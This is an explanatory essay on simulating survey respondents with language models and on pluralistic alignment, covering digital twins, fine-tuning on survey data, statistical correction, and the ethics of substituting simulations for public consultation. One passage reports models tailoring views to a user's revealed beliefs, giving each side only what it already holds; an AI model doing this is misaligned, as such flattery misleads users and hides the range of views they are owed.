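Park and colleagues collected far more about each person. An AI interviewer interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. Participants then took the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. In the 2026 revision of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each participant. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict and dropped questions that overlapped with the interview.

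The table shows the share of General Social Survey answers that matched. The last column rescales each result so that 0% is the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and 100% is people's consistency with their own answers after two weeks.

| Information about each person | Answers matched | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
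| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Both, with a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can tell particular people apart, and it also shows how little demographics contribute. Two hours may be more than the method needs, because randomly deleting 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Decision trees using demographics and survey answers reached 72.6%, about the same as Claude, but they had to learn from other participants' answers to the same questions and Claude did not.

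The extra information also reduced most of the distortions in the sample as a whole, typically by about half. The relative spread of the answers rose from 0.70 with demographics alone to 0.87 with interviews and surveys, and excess correlations between questions shrank by 60%. Simulated experiments still exaggerated treatment effects by a median factor of 4.9, down from 8.2, so they remain unreliable for estimating how many people a real experiment needs.

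Knowing more about the players did not improve Claude's predictions in the economic games. Its predictions were never closer to people's choices than the average choice was, and its simulated players still acted too much like people who care only about money. This may help explain why the digital twins in the *Funhouse Mirrors* study did so badly despite having hundreds of answers from each person. Those twins faced new experiments and tasks, while the General Social Survey asks about matters that people also discuss when they describe their lives. The participants were all Americans who answered in English, so the same gains may not occur elsewhere.

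### Training on survey results

Fine-tuning uses survey data to change the model instead of the prompt. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven open models to predict how a whole country answers. In the World Values Survey, for example, 15% of Andorrans are very interested in politics, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. Training adjusts the model so that its probabilities for the four answer letters come closer to these shares, by reducing:

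loss = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the share of people who chose an answer, q is the model's probability for it, and the sum covers all the options. The training data covered 150 questions in 46 countries. Cao and colleagues then tested the models on countries and topics left out of that data. They also ran each test with the wrong country's name in the prompt. These are the results for the tuned version of Llama 3 8B, where 1 means the predicted and real distributions are identical.

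| Test | Before training | After training, wrong country | After training, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

Training helped in every test, but the trained model was still less accurate on new questions than on familiar ones, even in countries it had trained on. When the prompt named the wrong country (middle column), about three-quarters of the gain remained on familiar questions in African countries, and nearly nine-tenths remained on new questions in familiar countries. So the model had mostly learned how people in general spread their answers over survey options, and less about how countries differ.

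All the models, trained or not, also made countries more alike than they really are. The tuned Llama varied less from country to country after training than before. A 2025 study by Adilazuarda and colleagues similarly found that training on World Values Survey data alone can make a model portray cultural norms as more alike and interfere with its factual knowledge. A developer who checks only the average error could miss this loss of variation, because moving every country toward a common pattern can reduce that error.

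Other researchers have had the same difficulty with new questions. Suh and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the answers of American subgroups, and Abels and colleagues cite that work as evidence that such models do worse on questions they were not trained on. Kim and Lee's method for filling gaps in the General Social Survey also did worse on new questions.

A much larger training set did not remove the problem. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained a model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries. Imam founded the company that sells the system. The model receives a national result and predicts how a group, such as young women, differs from it. On held-out questions, nearly all from surveys it had trained on, an average of 4.5% of a group's predicted answers would have had to change to match the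 real distribution. By the same measure, assuming that every group answers like the nation gave an error of 5.6%, and a simple statistical model gave 5.1%. On a sample of results for new questions, Claude Opus 5.5, without any such training, had an error of 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for Imam's model. Claude was also more accurate on surveys from after the base model's release, most of which repeated earlier questions. On those surveys, even adding each group's last known difference to the new national figure was more accurate than Imam's model, though less accurate than Claude.

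### Correcting the total with real answers

If a model's errors are hard to prevent, a researcher can measure them and subtract them. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question for 10,000 simulated people, and 60% say yes. The researcher also asks 200 real people, chosen at random from the population, and simulates those same 200. The model has 62% of them saying yes, but only 50% really do. It is therefore 12 points too high, and the corrected estimate is:

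60% − (62% − 50%) = 48%

Statisticians call this kind of method prediction-powered inference. On average it gives the right answer however biased the model is, provided that the 200 are a random sample and the 10,000 personas represent the same population. The size of the simulated sample makes the result look more precise than it is, because the estimate of the error still comes from 200 people:

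variance of the estimate = variance of simulated answers / 10,000 + variance of the model's errors / 200

The second part is much larger than the first. Its size depends on how often the model gets individual people right, as this table shows for the same example.

| Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 real people alone | ±6.9 points |
| Corrected, model right about 80% of individuals | ±6.0 points |
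| Corrected, model right about 50% of individuals | ±9.7 points |

Even with a good model, the gain is less than a point. Simulating a million people instead of 10,000 would leave the margin at about 6.0. With the poor model, the researcher would have done better to ignore the simulation. The break-even point here is about 74% of individuals.

A refined version of the method avoids this loss by giving the simulation less weight when it predicts people badly. With a very large simulated sample, the real respondents are then worth:

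effective number of people = n / (1 − r²)

Here n is the number of real people and r is the correlation between their answers and the simulated ones. At a correlation of 0.20, the average for the digital twins, 200 real people plus the simulated answers give an estimate about as precise as 208 real people alone. At 0.6, they would match about 312. So how well a model predicts each person's answers matters even to a pollster who only wants a total.

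The correction applies to one question and one population at a time. Models err in different directions on different questions, so a researcher cannot reuse the 12-point correction on another question. A correction for a minority group with 20 members in the sample would depend on those 20 people. The correction also fixes only the estimate and leaves the wrong answers among the 10,000 simulated respondents unchanged.

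### Where the data run out

The remedies with the largest gains used answers from the people being simulated, or at least answers to the same questions from people elsewhere. Abels and colleagues could build Ghanaian personas because the World Values Survey had interviewed Ghanaians. Cao and colleagues' models predicted answers from African countries fairly well on questions that people in 46 other countries had already answered, but were much less accurate on new questions. Where surveys are rare, researchers may lack both the respondents to base personas on and the totals for calibration. Two hundred new interviews would allow a statistical correction, but drawing a random sample can be difficult and expensive in a country without good population records.

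For the distant past, even that is impossible. Training on period text removes most later knowledge but does not supply the opinions of people who never wrote any down. Backstories are the only remedy here that needs no record of anyone's opinions. A historian could have a vintage base model write thousands of them and match them to the 1880 census. But without an opinion survey from that year, nobody could tell whether the backstories made the simulated opinions more accurate.

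## What do the failures show about representing plural human values?

An AI assistant used in many countries has to answer questions about religion, family and politics for people who disagree about all of them. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to reflect the differing values of many people. How much simulation failures matter for pluralistic alignment depends on what the system is supposed to do.

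Suppose a city is considering closing more streets to cars. An AI system could describe public opinion by estimating how many residents support the plan. It could voice particular perspectives by explaining how the plan looks to a shopkeeper or a wheelchair user. Or it could decide what the city should do by recommending a plan that takes due account of everyone affected.

A model can describe a city's overall opinion accurately and still misrepresent the groups within it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other choosing a certain answer. A model that reverses these percentages still gets the correct total of 50%, but it badly misrepresents each group. A model can also voice a view well without knowing how many people hold it. Even a perfect account of residents' opinions would not settle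 whether a small convenience for most of them outweighs a serious loss of access for a few.

Matching past decisions doesn't show that a system will decide as people want. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how closely models followed organizations' own ways of making decisions. In one field, some models followed the organization's approach much more closely than others, yet they all matched its decisions about equally often. These models could therefore decide differently on a new kind of case.

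### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. A steerable model faithfully adopts a viewpoint on request, and a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. The table uses invented percentages to apply these definitions to Wu and Bodhwani's example question, whether a city should expand car-free streets.

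| Form | What the model should do | Simulation failure that threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Set out the case for closing many streets, for closing them with exemptions, and for keeping the present rules | Leaving out less common views |
| Steerable | When told to put access for people with limited mobility first, apply that priority consistently | Stereotyping the group or viewpoint named |
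| Distributional | Over many runs, give the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, if residents are split that way | Variance compression |

A model with distributional pluralism describes how views are spread across a population, and one with steerable pluralism voices a particular view when asked. Overton pluralism gives someone making a decision a fuller picture of the options, but the model doesn't choose one.

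Sorensen and colleagues point out that one model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions. A model that lists every view in each reply cannot also give one view per reply, with each view appearing as often as people hold it. Tuning seems to replace one form of pluralism with another. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that tuned models write longer replies, each covering what a base model would spread over several. This makes the replies differ less from one another, which is bad for a silicon sample. But a user who reads only one reply may learn about more views.

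### Tests of the three forms

In a demanding recent test of distributional pluralism, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6 Sol answer eight policy questions as 640 South Koreans, each with a demographic profile and a written life story. On one question about work and family, all 640 chose the same position, which only 61% of real respondents favored. Across questions and groups, the average gap between simulated and real responses was 29 percentage points. When real groups differed, the simulated ones differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51.

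None of the six models got the direction right in more than half of the comparisons, and their average gaps were between 23 and 31 points. The personas helped a little, since GPT-6 Sol's gap was 41 points without one. But nearly all of the improvement came from four demographic facts, and the life stories added nothing. Jang and colleagues ran every model with its reasoning mode off and had each persona choose one side. In other tests, models did better when they estimated a whole group's percentages, so the result is stronger evidence against simulated citizens than against models' knowledge of Korea.

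*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) improved the distributions predicted by small open models by generating perspectives for people with different demographic traits and combining the resulting predictions. This reduced the distance from survey answers by 8% to 26% compared with an earlier method. Such averages can hide the loss of a minority view. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The prediction misplaces only a tenth of the answers, but it completely omits the view held by 10% of people.

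For steerable pluralism, the usual mistake is to treat any change in a model's answers as success. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether the change brings the model closer to the people named in the prompt:

gain = distance from the group before steering − distance after steering

On the question about sex between unmarried adults, for example, naming Russia moved Durmus and colleagues' model from about 30 points below the real figure for "morally unacceptable" to about 43 points above it, increasing the error by about 13 points.

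In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans to write their views on questions such as gun control and then rate how well replies from eight models represented them. Participants also voted on each other's statements, and software grouped those who voted alike. A model covered a group's view if the group's average rating of its reply was at least 4 out of 5. Gun control produced six groups. A reply that satisfied only the largest group, with 61% of participants, and another with 5% would score 2/6, or 0.33, if groups counted equally and 0.66 if they were weighted by size.

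The eight models' average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 means every view is covered. Counting a view as covered if any of the models represented it would raise the score only to 0.69. A perfect score may be unattainable, because people who share an opinion don't always agree on whether a text represents it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study covered only Americans. Among the studies that met their criteria, Wu and Bodhwani found none that tested whether models cover the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

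Scores like these also depend on what users reveal about themselves. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models cover fewer views when the user's beliefs have been revealed. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism can then collapse within a single conversation. If a model gives conservatives conservative views and liberals liberal views, its replies as a whole might closely match the population's opinions even though each user sees only one side.

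Language models cover the topics people discuss better than the views people hold on them. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 with persona prompts wrote reviews that mentioned 98% of the topics in human reviews, but all the models covered considerably fewer of the reviewers' perspectives. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models also overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a set of arguments contains and misread passages in which a writer concedes a point. Researchers therefore need to check automated scores for Overton pluralism against people's own judgments.

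### Deciding for people who disagree

Sorensen and colleagues also propose a type of benchmark that is closer to deciding. It treats people as a jury, estimates how each of them would rate an outcome, and combines the n ratings into one score:

score = [(r₁^(1−α) + … + rₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much the lowest ratings count. At α = 0 the score is the ordinary average. At α = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the ratings), and as α grows without limit, only the lowest rating matters. Suppose three residents rate two street plans from 1 to 10:

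| Plan | Ratings | α = 0 | α = 1 | Lowest rating only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close many streets | 9, 9, 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Close a few, with exemptions | 6, 6, 5 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5 |

Closing many streets does better on the average, while the milder plan does better on the other two scores. Even if the city knew the ratings perfectly, it could not use them to determine α, because that choice depends on how much inequality is acceptable. Some philosophers also deny that such values can be traded off on a common scale.

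Errors in describing people still affect the decision. If a simulation made the residents too alike and put the third resident's rating of the first plan at 4 instead of 1, the plan's score at α = 1 would rise to 6.9 and the choice would flip, even though that resident has the most to lose.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a politically neutral reply as one that wins as much approval as possible from opposing sides while keeping their approval equal. They had 7,434 Americans state their positions on issues such as abortion and then rate replies by GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models. By default, every model except Grok won more approval from liberals on average. But when the researchers had GPT 5.4 write a short paragraph for each side, approval from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval of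 these balanced replies was less than 10% lower than their approval of replies that took only their own side.

This encouraging result doesn't contradict the low scores for Overton pluralism. Stray and colleagues divided people into two sides per issue, so a reply could satisfy both and still leave out several of the six views on gun control. It is also easier to write a reply that both sides approve of than to make a decision they both approve of. A reply can present the case for and against closing a street, but the city has to either close it or leave it open.

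### Simulated people in place of consultation

In March 2026, the American news outlet Axios published findings from an AI company, Aaru, on public trust in doctors and nurses. *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, recounts that the findings came from computer simulations and that nobody had surveyed real people. Readers of the article could not have known this.

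Such methods are tempting partly because fewer people now respond to surveys, which makes polling much more expensive (University of Michigan Alumni Association, *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys*, 2026). *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to use AI in place of human participants in research and product development. Fourteen promised greater speed, eight lower costs, and eight more diverse data. Six argued that simulations would protect people from harm, for example by testing what to say to someone who is suicidal without involving anyone at risk.

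The case for simulation is stronger when the people concerned are absent. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested this at a three-day assembly of 19 students on campus sustainability. Their software listened to the discussion, invented people whom the assembly might affect, and stated objections they might raise. Several of these invented people owned small local businesses, and the students later recommended asking an expert panel what the university's plans would cost such businesses. Participants said the tool raised perspectives they had missed, but one warned that it could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". The warning is apt, because the organizers could have invited real business owners who lived or worked nearby.

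Some people cannot take part in decisions that affect them. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), participants trained an AI agent to make medical care decisions for them in case they later became unable to speak for themselves. They could at least agree to this in advance and correct the agent. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) says that designers of energy systems must consider future generations, even though nobody can consult them directly. A simulation of people in 2150 would have even less evidence to draw on than one of people in 1880, who left some writing. It could suggest concerns worth discussing, but calling its output the views of future people would be misleading.

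Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may overcome many practical problems, such as inaccurate answers and missing minority views. Their main objection would apply even to an accurate simulation. They argue that participation should give people some power over a project as well as supply data about them. Real participants can withhold information, drop out, complain or report unethical conduct to the authorities, so replacing them with simulations takes away their chance to refuse and leaves the developers with more control. Agnew and colleagues find this especially troubling when the simulated people belong to groups that researchers have historically excluded or exploited.

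Agnew and colleagues also argue that simulation undermines understanding. When someone rates a website two out of seven, a researcher assumes that the person means roughly what the researcher would mean in that position. If an alien pressed the button for the same score, the researcher would have no reason to record a preference. They think researchers have no basis for making that assumption about an AI's answer either. This argument is weaker than the one about power, because researchers can check whether simulated answers predict human ones without assuming that the model means anything by them.

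The objection about power depends on how much power participants had to begin with. Someone who earns a few dollars for checking the wording of a questionnaire has little influence over the study, so they lose little influence if a simulation replaces them. A public consultation is different because its purpose is to give people a say. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a government with a duty to consult a community cannot fulfill it by asking a model what the community would say, because people have political standing as well as opinions. It says personas can still help anticipate objections before a consultation. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* warns that pressure to save money may gradually lead governments to replace consultations with simulations.

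Some proposals would give each person a digital representative. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, fine-tuned models to stand in for particular individuals in a group seeking consensus. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes a similar project in which researchers trained models to predict Brazilians' political preferences from survey data. If people could choose, inspect and overrule their representative, the objection about consent would be much weaker. But models are still poor at predicting how a particular person will answer an unfamiliar question.

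Simulated consultation also fails to reproduce what happens when people talk. In the Korean study, groups of six personas debated for three rounds, and 35% to 50% of the personas changed sides. When Jang and colleagues had the same personas speak without seeing what the others said, the groups reached nearly the same final positions in five of the six models, so most of the apparent persuasion did not depend on the other speakers. The researchers also built personas from the records of 498 people surveyed before a 2017 public deliberation on two nuclear reactors. These personas reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

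Jang and colleagues conclude that such debates are better for bringing out arguments than for standing in for a public. AI can also assist a consultation among real people. *Agora* (2026) cites work by Tessler and colleagues in which AI drafted statements of common ground for groups, whose members often preferred them to statements by human mediators. The participants could reject a draft that misrepresented them, which a simulated citizen cannot do for anyone.

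### Asking people directly

Developers can also collect judgments about AI from many kinds of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, participants described their values and wrote a short "constitution" for how an AI should behave, then started conversations on topics of their choice and rated replies from up to four models. Each rating is linked to the rater's profile, so researchers can see who disagrees with whom instead of averaging all the ratings.

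But people can only choose among the replies they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, collecting more ratings won't reveal this difference.

One study showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India replies that expressed different values, then compared their choices with what 21 models wrote by default. On the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, almost all the models' English replies leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range that the models covered. Because model replies cover such a narrow range, standard training methods could not teach a model to favor traditional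 values using replies from the PRISM dataset.

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues prompted one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", instead of drawing four replies independently. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. The models could therefore express these values but seldom did so unless prompted. They used this method to build a new data set, Community Alignment, in which people from the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons.

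| Data set | People | What they judged | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, from 75 countries | Replies in conversations they started themselves | Replies too alike, and few people rated the same ones |
| Community Alignment | From five countries | Replies written to express different values | No political questions |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | 1,208 Americans | How well a reply represents their own view | One country |
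| Stray and colleagues | 7,434 Americans | Whether they approve of a reply on a disputed issue | One country and two sides per issue |

These data sets record the judgments of real people who agreed to take part, which answers part of Agnew and colleagues' objection. By their standard, participants should also help set the agenda and have some recourse if they dislike the outcome, but rating replies gives them neither.

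### Values that change

A data set of preferences also goes out of date. Agnew and colleagues use the term "value lock-in" for the way a model keeps the attitudes of the period when it was trained. A model trained before 2018, for example, could not have predicted how concern about social media privacy would change from March of that year. Even the commercial models that Daryani and colleagues tested in 2026 gave answers that best matched surveys from several years earlier.

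Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry in *ProgressGym* about a more lasting kind of lock-in. If models influence what people believe, and developers then train new models on those people's writing and ratings, present values could reinforce themselves, including any moral mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' study shows how one generation of models could pass its values to the next, even though developers replace models often. When existing models write all the candidate replies, people cannot steer the next model toward a value that none of the replies expresses.

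ProgressGym treats old texts as evidence of how moral views change. Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and further trained two versions of Llama 3 on each century's text, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past. To compare the values of any two models, they asked each model about 5,000 questions on moral dilemmas and worldviews and condensed the answers into 19 numbers. The project sets three challenges for an AI system that moves through the centuries: keeping up with people's values, predicting later ones, and interacting with people whose values its own output affects.

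One way to predict values is to extend the latest trend in a straight line:

next = 2 × latest − previous

If a preference scored 0.2 in one century and 0.35 in the next, extrapolation forecasts 0.5 for the century after that. With one training method, extrapolation scored 29.5 on the second challenge, compared with 23.3 for keeping up with each century. With another method, it scored 30.1, compared with 31.7. These results, which Qiu and colleagues call exploratory, give no clear reason to prefer extrapolation.

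The models standing in for past people are a larger problem, because all of them began as Llama 3 and kept its present-day knowledge. A system could appear to predict later values when these models had been expressing some of them all along. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect historical values only to a limited extent and that the texts lack cultural diversity. More than 99% of the documents are in English, and legal documents make up about two-thirds of the text by length, so the collection mostly records what lawyers, judges and legislators wrote.

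The project's measure of progress is also philosophically questionable because it treats later values as better. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about which direction moral change should take, but a system scores higher the closer it is to the values of later centuries. The abolition of slavery supports treating later values as better, but the spread of racial theories in the nineteenth century does not. A system that adopted those theories a century early would have scored higher for it. Old texts can show that values changed, but judging whether they improved takes a moral argument.

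### Accurate simulations of prejudice

Most Americans in Gallup's 1936 poll disapproved of working wives, and a historical model would describe the period well if most of its simulated Americans did too. But an employer at the time could not have justified dismissing married women on that evidence alone, because no survey or simulation can show that other people's disapproval is a good reason to take away someone's job.

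The same reasoning applies to present-day opinion. One limitation of distributional pluralism, according to Sorensen and colleagues, is that a model which matches a population will repeat harmful views as often as people hold them. They suggest allowing only answers within a window of reasonableness, but someone has to set its limits. They count an answer as reasonable if large parts of the population would agree with it, so the majority view of 1936 would have qualified. They also allow further restrictions, such as safety rules, but these have to be based on something other than popularity.

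Public opinion should still carry weight, and a city that ignored what residents want from their streets would be governing badly. But the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished preferences about what one receives oneself, such as a resident's wish for a quieter street, from preferences about what other people receive, such as a wish to keep a minority out of the neighborhood. He argued that counting the second kind denies people equal treatment, because their share then depends on how much others respect them. The two kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart, but a simulation that reports only how many residents support a plan doesn't distinguish them at all.

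If developers removed prejudice from every model, a city using one to predict hostility to a new mosque would get too low an estimate, leaving officials and worshippers unprepared. Safeguards against prejudice belong in the rules for what a system may recommend, because the people affected can dispute those rules openly but would have no way of noticing that a developer had quietly adjusted the simulated public.
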